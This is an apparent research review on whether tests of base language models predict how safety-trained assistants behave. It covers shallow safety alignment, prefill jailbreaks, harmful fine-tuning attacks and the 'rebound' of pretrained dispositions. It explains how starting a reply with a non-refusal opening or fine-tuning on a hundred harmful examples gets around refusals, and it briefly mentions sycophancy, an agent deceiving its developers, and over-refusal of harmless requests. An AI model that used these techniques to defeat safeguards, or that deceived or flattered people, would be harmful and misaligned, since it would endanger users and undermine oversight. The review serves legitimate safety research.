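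The researchers made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model partway through its training, after 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text: general web pages, web pages filtered in another way, discussions of norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft replies, along with critiques and revisions of them. The researchers then gave all six copies the same post-training and repeated this step three times.

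After supervised fine-tuning, the six models were close in instruction following, general ability and refusal of harmful requests. The web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%. No other model's refusal rate differed significantly from the safety-text model's.

The models diverged during preference tuning, which rewarded generally better replies rather than safety in particular. All the models then refused a smaller share of harmful requests, a drop that Lu and colleagues call refusal erosion. The drop was 32.2 percentage points for the web-text model and 24.0 for the safety-text model, leaving them refusing about 57% and 64% of harmful requests respectively. The safety-text model now refused significantly more than every other model except the one trained on educational material.

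Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. The researchers trained the web-text and safety-text models on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. Refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and by 6.1 in the safety-text model.

The order of the data also mattered. Two other models were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, refusal fell by 2.6 points for the model trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points for the model trained on it first.

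The toxicity experiment fits this pattern. The gap between the clean and 10%-toxic models was under two points after supervised fine-tuning and more than 11 after preference tuning. In both cases, an evaluator who measured the outcome after supervised fine-tuning would have concluded that the pretraining data made little difference.

Lu and colleagues begin their comparison after supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether a base-model test would have revealed the difference in advance. An ordinary completion test might not have, because the safety-text model had been trained on many unsafe drafts and might have continued a harmful opening with more unsafe text.

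The effect also depends heavily on the size of the final text relative to the model's earlier training. The safety text's advantage was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equalled about 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 at about 0.1%, and 0.5 at about 0.01%. The 3.0 figure is uncertain because its standard deviation between runs was 4.5. Adding a few hundred million tokens to a model already trained on trillions would probably have little effect.

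The safety-text model had a higher refusal rate, but it also refused harmless requests more often, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' replies were. A validation study that scored only refusals would have overstated how useful the safety text was.

### Behaviour that base models barely show

Some default behaviours are almost absent from the base model. A test for such a behaviour gives every base model nearly the same score, so it can't predict which assistant will show the behaviour most.

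One example is a preference for harmless tasks. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) uses text in which a user proposes flipping a fair coin to decide which task the assistant will do. Many post-trained models predict that the coin will select the harmless task, as though their preference could affect the toss. Base models of every size treat the coin as fair, except for a mild bias in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

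The bias varies considerably among post-trained models. It generally grows with size within each family, and it is weaker in Llama models than in Qwen models of similar size. A base-model score near zero would predict none of these differences. Qwen, the family with the strongest bias after post-training, is also the one whose largest base model already shows some bias. This hints at a connection between the two, though it is only a single case.

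Base-model measurements can also fail to predict sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares post-trained models with their base versions on questions containing cues that can sway the answer. The base models almost never followed the cues, even on prompts where the post-trained versions did.

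The researchers also looked for early signs of these biases in the base models' internal activations. They found only a weak signal, and its direction differed from the one in the post-trained models. The cosine similarity between the two directions (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated) averaged between 0.04 and 0.10 in four model families and 0.19 in Qwen. Examining the base models' activations would therefore have given little more warning than testing their answers.

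The models in *Safety Pretraining* had the opposite problem, since their base scores differed widely but their default behaviour after safety training hardly did.

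## What does shallow safety alignment reveal about the model underneath?

Safety training may have removed the differences between the models in *Safety Pretraining*, or it may have hidden them by giving all the models the same habit of refusing. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) gives evidence that this kind of hiding happens. In the two model families it studied, safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of replies to harmful requests, which the paper calls shallow safety alignment. If the rest of a reply still comes from something close to the base model, a base-model test could show what the assistant will do when something stops it from opening with its usual refusal.

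### A few words that make a base model look safe

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and to the aligned versions their developers released after safety training. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The aligned versions refused in almost fixed phrases. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 97%.

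The researchers then started the base models' replies with a short refusal and let the models write the rest. The table gives the share of harmful replies, with a range across the five refusal phrases they tried.

| Model | Base, free reply | Base, after a refusal opening | Aligned, free reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% | 2.1% |

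Starting a base model's replies with a few words of refusal prevented most of the harmful ones without any safety training. People who start by refusing seldom go on to help, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful replies just by making refusal openings likely, without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

To see whether the aligned models had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared them with their base models one token at a time. They used harmful replies that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. At each position k, both versions saw the request x and the reply so far, y_<k, and predicted the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two predictions are:

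D_KL(aligned || base) at k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k)].

Here π is the probability a model assigns to a token, and the sum is over every possible next token v. The result is 0 when the two models' predictions match, and it grows as the aligned model assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

In an invented case with only two possible tokens, suppose the aligned model gives a refusal word a probability of 98% and the base model gives it 10%. The divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.90), or about 2.16. If the two models later give the same word 55% and 50%, the divergence is only about 0.005.

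In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, and the aligned models' behaviour fitted this pattern. The aligned Llama almost never gave a harmful reply when it wrote the whole reply itself. When the reply already began with harmful text, it continued harmfully 42% of the time after the shortest opening and 57% after the longest.

### From later tokens to the base model

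The probability of a harmful reply h is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_>1 | x, h₁).

Training can make the whole reply very unlikely by reducing only the first factor. In an extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first factor is 0 and the second is still 1, so a jailbreak only has to restore the first.

If training leaves the second factor unchanged, it has the same value in the base model, so evaluators can measure it before post-training begins. This is the strongest mechanistic reason to expect base-model measurements to predict behaviour after an attack. Without such a reason, a correlation between base and post-trained scores in one set of models may not hold in the next.

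The Llama figures roughly match what the argument predicts. The base model replied harmfully 69% of the time, and the aligned model did so 57% of the time when given a non-refusal opening. However, the two tests differed because the base model generated its own openings. To apply the argument properly, an evaluator should give both models the same non-refusal openings.

In another invented example, base model A refuses half of all harmful requests and answers the rest harmfully 90% of the time, so it gives harmful answers to 45% of requests overall. Base model B refuses only 10% and answers the rest harmfully 60% of the time, which makes 54% overall, so it looks worse. Shallow safety training then teaches both to refuse nearly all harmful requests. A jailbreak that gets past the refusal now produces harm 90% of the time in A and 60% in B. The completion test in *Safety Pretraining* comes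 closer than a plain request to measuring how often a model answers harmfully when it doesn't refuse, because the test supplies the start of a harmful text.

Later tokens also seem to change more than the argument assumes. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a divergence between the base and aligned models of about 1.8 early in the reply and 0.5 later on for Llama 3.1 8B. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.5 means the aligned model gives the tokens it tends to choose about 1.6 times the probability the base model gives them. Small differences also add up over a long reply. Five tokens at 1.8 total 9, while another hundred at 0.5 would total 50.

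Much of this remaining difference may be stylistic. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. But another result suggests that safety training still has some effect past the opening. Bach and colleagues penalised the base-favoured tokens as the model wrote, which amplifies any difference between the two models. Harmful completions after a short non-refusal opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by less than two points. If the models had been identical past the opening, the penalty would have had no difference to amplify. The openings in this test were very short, so the remaining effect may lie just after them.

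A falling divergence may have nothing to do with safety. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues that found the same decline in ordinary replies. The longer a reply gets, the more it limits what can sensibly come next, so any two competent models will tend to agree. The harmful continuations are therefore better evidence for the argument than the falling divergence.

### Why training stays near the opening

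Qi and colleagues attribute shallow safety alignment to the training examples. People who write model replies for supervised fine-tuning don't start helping with something harmful and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on replies that the model writes itself, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

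*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on the size of training updates. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the model's raw score for the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later word 99% because the refusal is already under way, the push is only 0.01.

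The theorem assumes that, beyond some position, the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε. At those positions, the gradient of its predictions is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the raw scores respond to weight changes. With ε = 0.01, √(2ε) is about 0.14, so updates there are weak.

Real models are much less certain than this. Lyu and colleagues measured later probabilities in two Llama base models and argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text. But when ε = 0.5, √(2ε) is 1, and the bound no longer guarantees a weak update. They accept that their measurements support only a softer version of the assumption. The theorem helps explain why real safety training tends to be shallow, but doesn't prove that it has to be.

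In their measurements, the base models became more confident in continuing both harmful replies and refusals. The researchers call this tendency to continue a reply the way it started "autoregressive consistency". It raises a different problem for base-model testing, because if every base model continues most harmful openings, their scores will be too similar to rank the assistants, even if the assistants inherit this behaviour.

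### Ability, compliance and choice

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training makes existing refusals more likely without removing the ability to produce harmful content. In a completion test, the evaluator supplies the opening of a compliant response, in effect making the decision to comply. The test therefore measures whether a base model can produce harmful content and does so after that opening.

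An agent that deceives its developers has to decide to do so without anyone writing the first words of its response. Whether a base model completes harmful instructions fluently or badly, it could become an agent that does this or one that never does, and the shallow-alignment argument gives no reason to expect either outcome.

The argument fits the two-choice questions that Tice and colleagues used especially badly. A single-letter answer comes at the first position of the reply, where Qi and colleagues found the largest change from post-training. They measured that change on harmful requests, so post-training might leave the first token unchanged on questions about AI behaviour. But the base model's answers would then persist because post-training didn't cover the subject, regardless of how deep the training was.

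Behaviour on long agentic tasks is also a poor target for base-model safety metrics. The assistant starts a new message after each tool result or user reply, so it repeatedly generates the first tokens of a message, where safety training may have the most influence. A base model's continuation of one harmful text doesn't include these restarts.

The argument may extend to harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama on 100 harmful examples. In six training steps, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the fine-tuning with strong limits on how far predictions for the first five tokens could move and weak limits on the rest. The final attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning and 86.2% with weak limits at every position.

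This suggests that harmful fine-tuning works largely by stopping the model from opening with a refusal, after which the model uses abilities it already had. It doesn't show that the model's wider dispositions return to those of its base model, which is a separate claim called rebound.

The argument therefore supports using harmful-completion tests to predict compliance when an attack gets past the refusal, but not to predict misaligned choices. It also gives no reason to trust two-choice or agentic scores from a base model.

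### Training that reaches further into the reply

Developers can make safety training deeper. Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama further on artificial replies that start harmfully and then switch to refusing. Its rate of harmful continuation fell from 42–57% to 3–5%, and it diverged more from the base model at later positions. On the same set of requests, the success rates of two other attacks fell from 37% to 18% and from 55% to 11%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

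This protection depends on where the harmful text appears. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of extra safety training and tested it with harmful text either at the start of a reply or partway through a refusal. The ranges in the table run from the shortest harmful passage to the longest.

| Extra training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
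| Ordinary refusals | 75% to 84% | 77% to 86% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4% to 21% | 18% to 34% |
| Recovery from later points in a refusal | 7% to 21% | 3% to 6% |

In the first row, starting with a refusal gave the model almost no protection. In the other two rows, the model recovered best from the kind of interruption it was trained on.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also think training on harmful starts works less well against unfamiliar attacks. They instead trained models to refuse while removing a "refusal direction" from the models' internal activations at random layers and token positions. Researchers can estimate this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The training cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. The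 paper does not cover fine-tuning attacks.

Deeper safety training weakens the case for predicting an assistant's behaviour from its base model. Qi and colleagues tested two aligned Llamas trained from the same base model. One produced harmful continuations up to 57% of the time, while the more deeply trained one did so less than 5% of the time. So a completion score that works for shallowly trained assistants could fail for deeply trained ones. Safety pretraining avoids this problem because it changes the base model itself.

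Harmful fine-tuning may partly restore the connection. When the researchers fine-tuned their deepened Llama on the harmful examples, its attack success rate rose to 55%, compared with 89% for the original. The deeper training helped, but the model was still far from safe.

### Moving the decision into the open

A short stretch of text can determine the rest of a reply, so *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to use that stretch to make an explicit safety decision. In each turn, the model assesses what the user wants, decides whether to comply or refuse, and then writes its reply. One version of the training rewards the model when its decision in the final turn matches the known nature of the conversation.

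Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 60% safe replies across five tests of multi-turn conversations. This rose to 66% with the new instructions alone and to 90% after training. Refusals of harmless requests also increased, from 10% to 20% on one test.

The researchers compared the trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions. The divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision, and then gradually disappeared. Qi and colleagues, in contrast, found the greatest change in the opening words.

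However, the comparison can't show how far the trained model had moved from a pretrained base model, because the model Ma and colleagues call the base is an instruction-tuned chat model. They also measured the divergence on replies that this chat model wrote without the new instructions, but marked where the decision falls in the trained model's own replies. The divergence therefore peaks where a decision usually falls, but the scored replies probably contained no decision.

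Their direct interventions are more convincing. When the researchers inserted a decision to refuse, even the untrained models replied safely every time. Inserting a decision to comply made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones remained far safer, so training had changed the replies as well as the decision.

The same kind of safety training can evidently reach different depths in different models. When harmful text followed a decision to refuse, the trained Llama lost its protection gradually, but the trained Qwen3-8B did only slightly better than its untrained version. A base-model completion score doesn't measure this difference, and it can't show how well an assistant will decide whether to refuse.

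### Do reasoning models still show the pattern?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that reasoning models seldom reconsider, even though writing out their thinking before they answer should give them more chances to do so. The study tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on harmful and harmless requests.

A simple classifier could use a model's internal state at the first token of its thinking to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the classifier rated the refused request as more likely to be refused between 84% and 95% of the time. The first token's text was a far weaker predictor. After the first fifth of the thinking, repeated continuations from the same point nearly always led to the same outcome.

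Ri and colleagues also compared each model with thinking on and off. The usual outcome was the same either way for 70% to 97% of the requests. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

These results show that models commit early, which is compatible with deep safety training. A model might commit to a refusal immediately because it has detected that the request is harmful, and still differ from its base model throughout the reply. The experiments compare different points in the same model's thinking, so they can't distinguish deep safety training from shallow alignment.

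Two other studies find that the internal refusal signal drops at opposite ends of the thinking. *First Token Matters* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families and finds a sharp drop at the first generated token. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examines partially aligned reasoning models and finds that the signal lasts until the final tokens of the thinking, then drops. Evaluators who test only one position could therefore miss the weakness in some models.

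Many recent models can still easily be made to answer requests they would normally refuse. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) tested attacks that start the model's response with a non-refusal opening. The most effective openings succeeded from 74% to over 90% of the time on most of the leading open-weight models tested, including reasoning models, although Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant.

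Reasoning models don't have to be shallowly aligned, though. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains them to reason about safety and reports a high divergence from the base model throughout replies to safety-related prompts, with little change on general ones. Evaluators can make the same comparison for any assistant whose base model they have. If the divergence stays high well into harmful replies, evaluators have less reason to expect the base model's completions to predict the assistant's.

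## Do base-model dispositions return when safety training wears off or is removed?

Qi and colleagues trained a safe Llama model on harmful examples, and after only six steps it complied with most harmful requests. The speed suggests that the base model's dispositions had survived safety training, but the model could also have learned the new behaviour from the harmful examples. The difference matters for validating base-model safety metrics, because they can only predict behaviour that the assistant inherits from the base model.

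### Return, persistence or acquisition

The return hypothesis is that an assistant that loses its safety training goes back to behaving like its base model. The persistence hypothesis is that it largely keeps the behaviour it learned in post-training. The acquisition hypothesis is that it takes on whatever behaviour the new training data contain.

Suppose that one base model complies with 70% of harmful requests and another with 30%, and that post-training lowers both rates to 2%. Somebody then fine-tunes both assistants on data in which every harmful request gets a harmful answer. The hypotheses predict the following compliance rates.

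| Hypothesis | Assistant from the 70% base | Assistant from the 30% base | Use of the base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | About 70% | About 30% | Predicts both the order and the values |
| Persistence | About 2% | About 2% | Adds nothing to a test of the assistant |
| Acquisition | Near 100% | Near 100% | Predicts little or nothing |

Whether further training uses harmless or harmful data determines which hypotheses an experiment can separate. If harmful behaviour rises after training on harmless data, that would favour the return of base-model dispositions, because the data contain no harmful behaviour to learn. If it stays stable, either the effects of safety training have persisted or the model becomes harmful only by learning from harmful data. A rise after training on harmful data would count against persistence, but the model could have either returned to its earlier dispositions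 or learned the behaviour from the new data.

Real models may both return to base-model dispositions and acquire new ones. The two can also overlap, since new data might bring out a persona that the model learned in pretraining, which is one explanation for emergent misalignment.

### Why a model might spring back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the main theoretical case that base-model dispositions return. It argues that language models have "elasticity", which consists of resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution during alignment. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return quickly to that distribution under contrary training, and the more thoroughly the model was aligned, the faster it returns.

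They treat a language model as a compression program. A program can store text in less space by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. A token with probability p ideally takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text therefore amounts to training it to compress that text.

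A model of limited size can't compress all its data perfectly. To keep the total compressed length short, it should fit the largest dataset best, even if it fits smaller ones less well. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that gives resources to its big city before its villages.

To make this precise, they represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences and cut the tree off at a depth that depends on the model's size. When they combine datasets, each branch gets the average of its probabilities in the separate datasets, weighted by their sizes. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ the data from later fine-tuning. Their theorem states that

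dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|.

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, k is very large, and l is very small. Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant". As the later data grow, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, for example, 550 billion tokens of base training and 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning would make k about 140.

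This result is weaker than the word "rebound" suggests. Both derivatives are positive, which on the paper's reading means that the model's fit to the pretraining data also gets worse, only more slowly. A model can forget alignment faster than pretraining without returning to its pretrained state.

The constant that Θ omits also matters. The proof assumes that the probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are far more likely than the rest, and α sets how rare those sequences are. By the paper's calculation, the alignment data's disadvantage is a factor of about k/α² rather than k. With k = 140 and α = 5, that factor is under 6. Ji and colleagues assume that α is large, and they list the Pareto assumption as the theory's main limitation.

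The theorem also ignores the order of training, because it describes a model that fits all three datasets together. If real training worked this way, alignment would barely work. For example, if a request led to harmful text 70% of the time in 550 billion tokens of pretraining data and never in 4 billion tokens of alignment data, the weighted average would still be 69.5%. Real safety training can reduce harmful replies to almost nothing because it comes last, and any later fine-tuning has the same advantage over it.

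### The resistance and rebound experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved a snapshot after each third of training. They collected each snapshot's replies to new prompts. They then trained earlier snapshots on later ones' replies (forward) and later snapshots on earlier ones' replies (backward), and compared the training losses.

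The loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were substantial, such as 0.227 against 0.323 for Llama 3 8B on general instructions, while others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama 2 7B on questions about common falsehoods. On the safety data, the gaps for the two Llama 2 models were between 0.0007 and 0.0142.

The consistency is impressive, but the two directions use different target text, and the earlier snapshots' replies may be easier for any model to predict. In the backward direction, the model is also relearning something it could do slightly earlier. Even the first snapshot had already received a third of the fine-tuning, so none of the comparisons tests a return to the base model.

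The rebound experiments address the question more directly. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe replies from the BeaverTails dataset in the other.

The models with more positive training started better, fell faster when the negative training began, and ended up worse. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast drop to rebound, and the levelling off to resistance once the model is close to its pretrained distribution again. The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data (2 to 3 trillion tokens).

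However, the unsafe examples themselves teach unsafe behaviour, which would also produce a fall in safety, then a levelling off once the model has learned what they teach. This learning can also explain the speed of the fall. A model with more safety training gives unsafe replies a lower probability, so each unsafe example produces a larger update, as in the 1 − p rule described by Lyu and colleagues.

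The models that started out better and ended up worse are harder to explain under either hypothesis. If every model were heading back to the same base model, the most heavily aligned ones should have ended up no worse than the others. Perhaps their longer training had taught them the format of the task and the difference between safe and unsafe replies, so they could learn more from each negative example. An experiment could test this guess by giving some models extra practice with the format but no extra safety training.

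Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, with negative film reviews first and positive ones second, and found the same pattern. This rules out an effect specific to positive data. But in both orders the final dataset pushes the model in the direction it moves, so the reversal also can't show whether the model is returning to an earlier disposition or learning the behaviour from that dataset.

### A control for the new data

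A useful control would be to train the base model on the same unsafe examples. Suppose it complies with 50% of harmful requests before this training and 95% after it. If the attacked assistant also ends up near 95%, the examples probably caused most of its compliance. If the assistant levels off near 50%, a return to the base model's dispositions becomes much more plausible.

Another control is to replace the unsafe examples with harmless ones. The theorem doesn't require the later data to oppose the alignment data, so elasticity should appear with harmless examples too.

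In a test of this kind, Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens, made up of about 1.86 million conversations containing multiple-choice questions and Python programming. At intervals, they measured how often the models chose misaligned actions.

The rates generally stayed close to their post-training levels, whatever the pretraining data, and the researchers found no evidence of elasticity. Ji and colleagues define elasticity as a return of base-model dispositions caused by far less data than the alignment used. The further training used about 18% as many tokens as the original supervised fine-tuning, so elasticity had plenty of opportunity to appear.

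The result is less informative for some models than for others. The model trained on stories of aligned AIs scored about 9% on the article questions both before and after post-training, so its stability is consistent with both return and persistence. The gap between the scores before and after post-training was only about three points for the filtered model and 11 for the unfiltered one.

The strongest part of the result comes from the model trained on stories of misaligned AIs, because post-training had lowered its rate from 50.8% to 20.9%. If harmless training generally wore away the effects of post-training, that rate should have risen a lot, but it didn't.

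Even so, the further training may have been too similar to the models' earlier training to change them much. Midtraining had already included the multiple-choice questions, and supervised fine-tuning had included the same material in chat form. The Python data came from the same developer's post-training collection as most of the fine-tuning data. A model that already predicts its training data well gets only small updates from it. Training on multiple-choice questions may also have helped stabilise the models' answers on a multiple-choice test.

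The experiment is decent evidence that base-model dispositions don't automatically return after just any further training, but it provides no evidence about what happens when someone deliberately removes the safety training.

### Harmless data that move a model towards its base

A different experiment did find movement towards the pretrained model after harmless fine-tuning. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

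They chose the examples in three ways: those with the largest gradients (which would change the model most), those with moderate gradients, and a random selection. They then measured how far each model's predictions diverged from those of the pretrained and aligned versions, and how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Examples | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned | Attack success rate |
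|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before this fine-tuning, the attack success rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. In both families, the less safe a model became, the closer its predictions were to those of its pretrained version. Because the data were harmless, the models can't have learned harmful answers directly from them, so this result is better evidence that base-model dispositions return than the rebound experiments are.

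This is still far from a full return, since even the least safe Llama remained much closer to the aligned version than to the pretrained one. The comparison also omits the divergence between the original aligned and pretrained versions, so we can't tell what fraction of the distance between them either model had covered.

Some of the shift may reflect style more than safety. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification, where the aligned models would normally write more. Learning to answer briefly could make a model's predictions more like those of its pretrained version and also make it less likely to open with a refusal.

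Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values. They compared directions only across the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most in each part of the network they examined. In one part of Qwen's final layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.119 for the examples with the largest gradients and 0.104 for those with moderate gradients. The middle layers showed no clear difference. The effect is small, and Bach and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

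Differences in the size of the updates might reconcile these findings with those of Tice and colleagues. If familiar questions and code produced small gradients, the models of Tice and colleagues would have behaved like the ones that Bach and colleagues trained on moderate examples. The studies also measured different outcomes, and harmless training may wear away refusals without changing choices about deception and power-seeking.

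### Safety that survived in agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* describes a case where further training weakened safety much less than expected. Benjamin Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools such as medical records or a file system. Most of the requests are legitimate, but the agent can cause harm by acting carelessly, such as by guessing a drug dose instead of asking.

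Plaut had expected to start with safe models and watch helpfulness training make them unsafe. However, the four instruction-tuned models he chose already scored poorly on safety, so he first trained them to be safer. He then used preference tuning to make them more helpful and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = [safety(S then H) − safety(H only)] / [safety(S only) − safety(H only)].

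S stands for safety training and H for helpfulness training. A persistence of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the gain from safety training, and 0 means that it removed all of it. In a hypothetical case where safety training alone gives a score of 2.5, helpfulness training alone gives 1.5, and safety training followed by helpfulness training gives 2.34, persistence is 0.84.

The average was 0.84 at both training strengths Plaut tried, with individual models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. But when the order was reversed and safety training came second, only 11% of the earlier helpfulness gain survived under one setting and 4% under the other. So models don't generally retain whatever they learn first. Plaut suggests that safe behaviour may already be close to a good solution for helpfulness, in which case the second stage would change it little.

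The helpfulness data were not chosen to be unsafe, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated across the examples (R² = 0.01). So the experiment resembles Tice and colleagues' harmless test more than a harmful fine-tuning attack. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective.

The main limitation for base-model testing is that the formula compares models with a version trained only for helpfulness, and all four models had already been through post-training when the experiment began. A persistence of 0.84 shows that the effects of one stage of post-training persisted through another, but it doesn't measure how close any of the models came to its pretrained behaviour.

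### Masked safety and an ambiguous "base"

In reasoning models, safe behaviour may also disappear while the mechanism behind it remains. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied Llama and Qwen models that developers had trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. These models often answered harmful requests, but protective prompts made them safer. On one test, the most effective prompt reduced harmful replies from 33% to 17% for Llama and from 45% to 23% for Qwen. Accuracy at mathematics fell by 11 points in both.

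The researchers then disabled weights that mattered for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples. Both models became safer, whereas disabling a random 20% of the weights made no difference. The researchers conclude that reasoning training masks the "base" model's safety mechanisms without erasing them.

In this paper, "base" usually means the ordinary model before reasoning training, and the comparisons are with aligned Llama and Qwen models. Reactivating such a model's safety behaviour would restore the effects of earlier post-training, so it would be evidence that those effects persist, not that pretrained behaviour returns. But the paper also states that developers did not build these reasoning models from aligned ones. If so, there was no earlier safety training for reasoning training to mask, and the refusals must have come from pretraining or from the reasoning examples.

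A model's ability to refuse when prompted is also weak evidence of a hidden safety mechanism. Qi and colleagues showed that base models with no safety training mostly continue a refusal once someone has written its first few words. The pruning result is harder to dismiss, but the method spared weights that mattered for safe replies, while the random pruning used as a control did not. Random pruning that spared the same weights would be a fairer control.

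The distinction between masked and erased behaviour is still useful, because two models can give the same harmful answers when only one has lost the ability to recognise harm. Based on Li and colleagues' approach, the test could include a short, standard safety prompt, since a model that then easily returns to safe answers has probably not fully reverted to its base.

### From one base model to many outcomes

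The Allen Institute for AI released intermediate versions of its OLMo 3 models, so a base model can be compared directly with several stages of its post-training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of the 7-billion-parameter versions on two sets of harmful requests. "Instruct" is the ordinary assistant and "Think" is the reasoning version. The table shows the share of final answers that an automated judge rated unsafe.

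| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Preference tuning then made both versions less safe. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning partly reversed this for Instruct and more than reversed it for Think. The largest overall loss in the table is for Instruct on AILuminate, where the final version had lost about 16% of its gain from supervised fine-tuning. On SORRY-Bench, Instruct had lost less than 3% of its gain. These later stages were not attempts to remove safety, but the results show that most of the original improvement can survive a good deal of further training.

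Latif and colleagues also tested five versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The base model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 39.0%, while the five versions ranged from 10.3% for the one trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. Some kinds of training made the model much safer, and one made it less safe. Because the five versions share a base model, they would all have the same score on any base-model metric.

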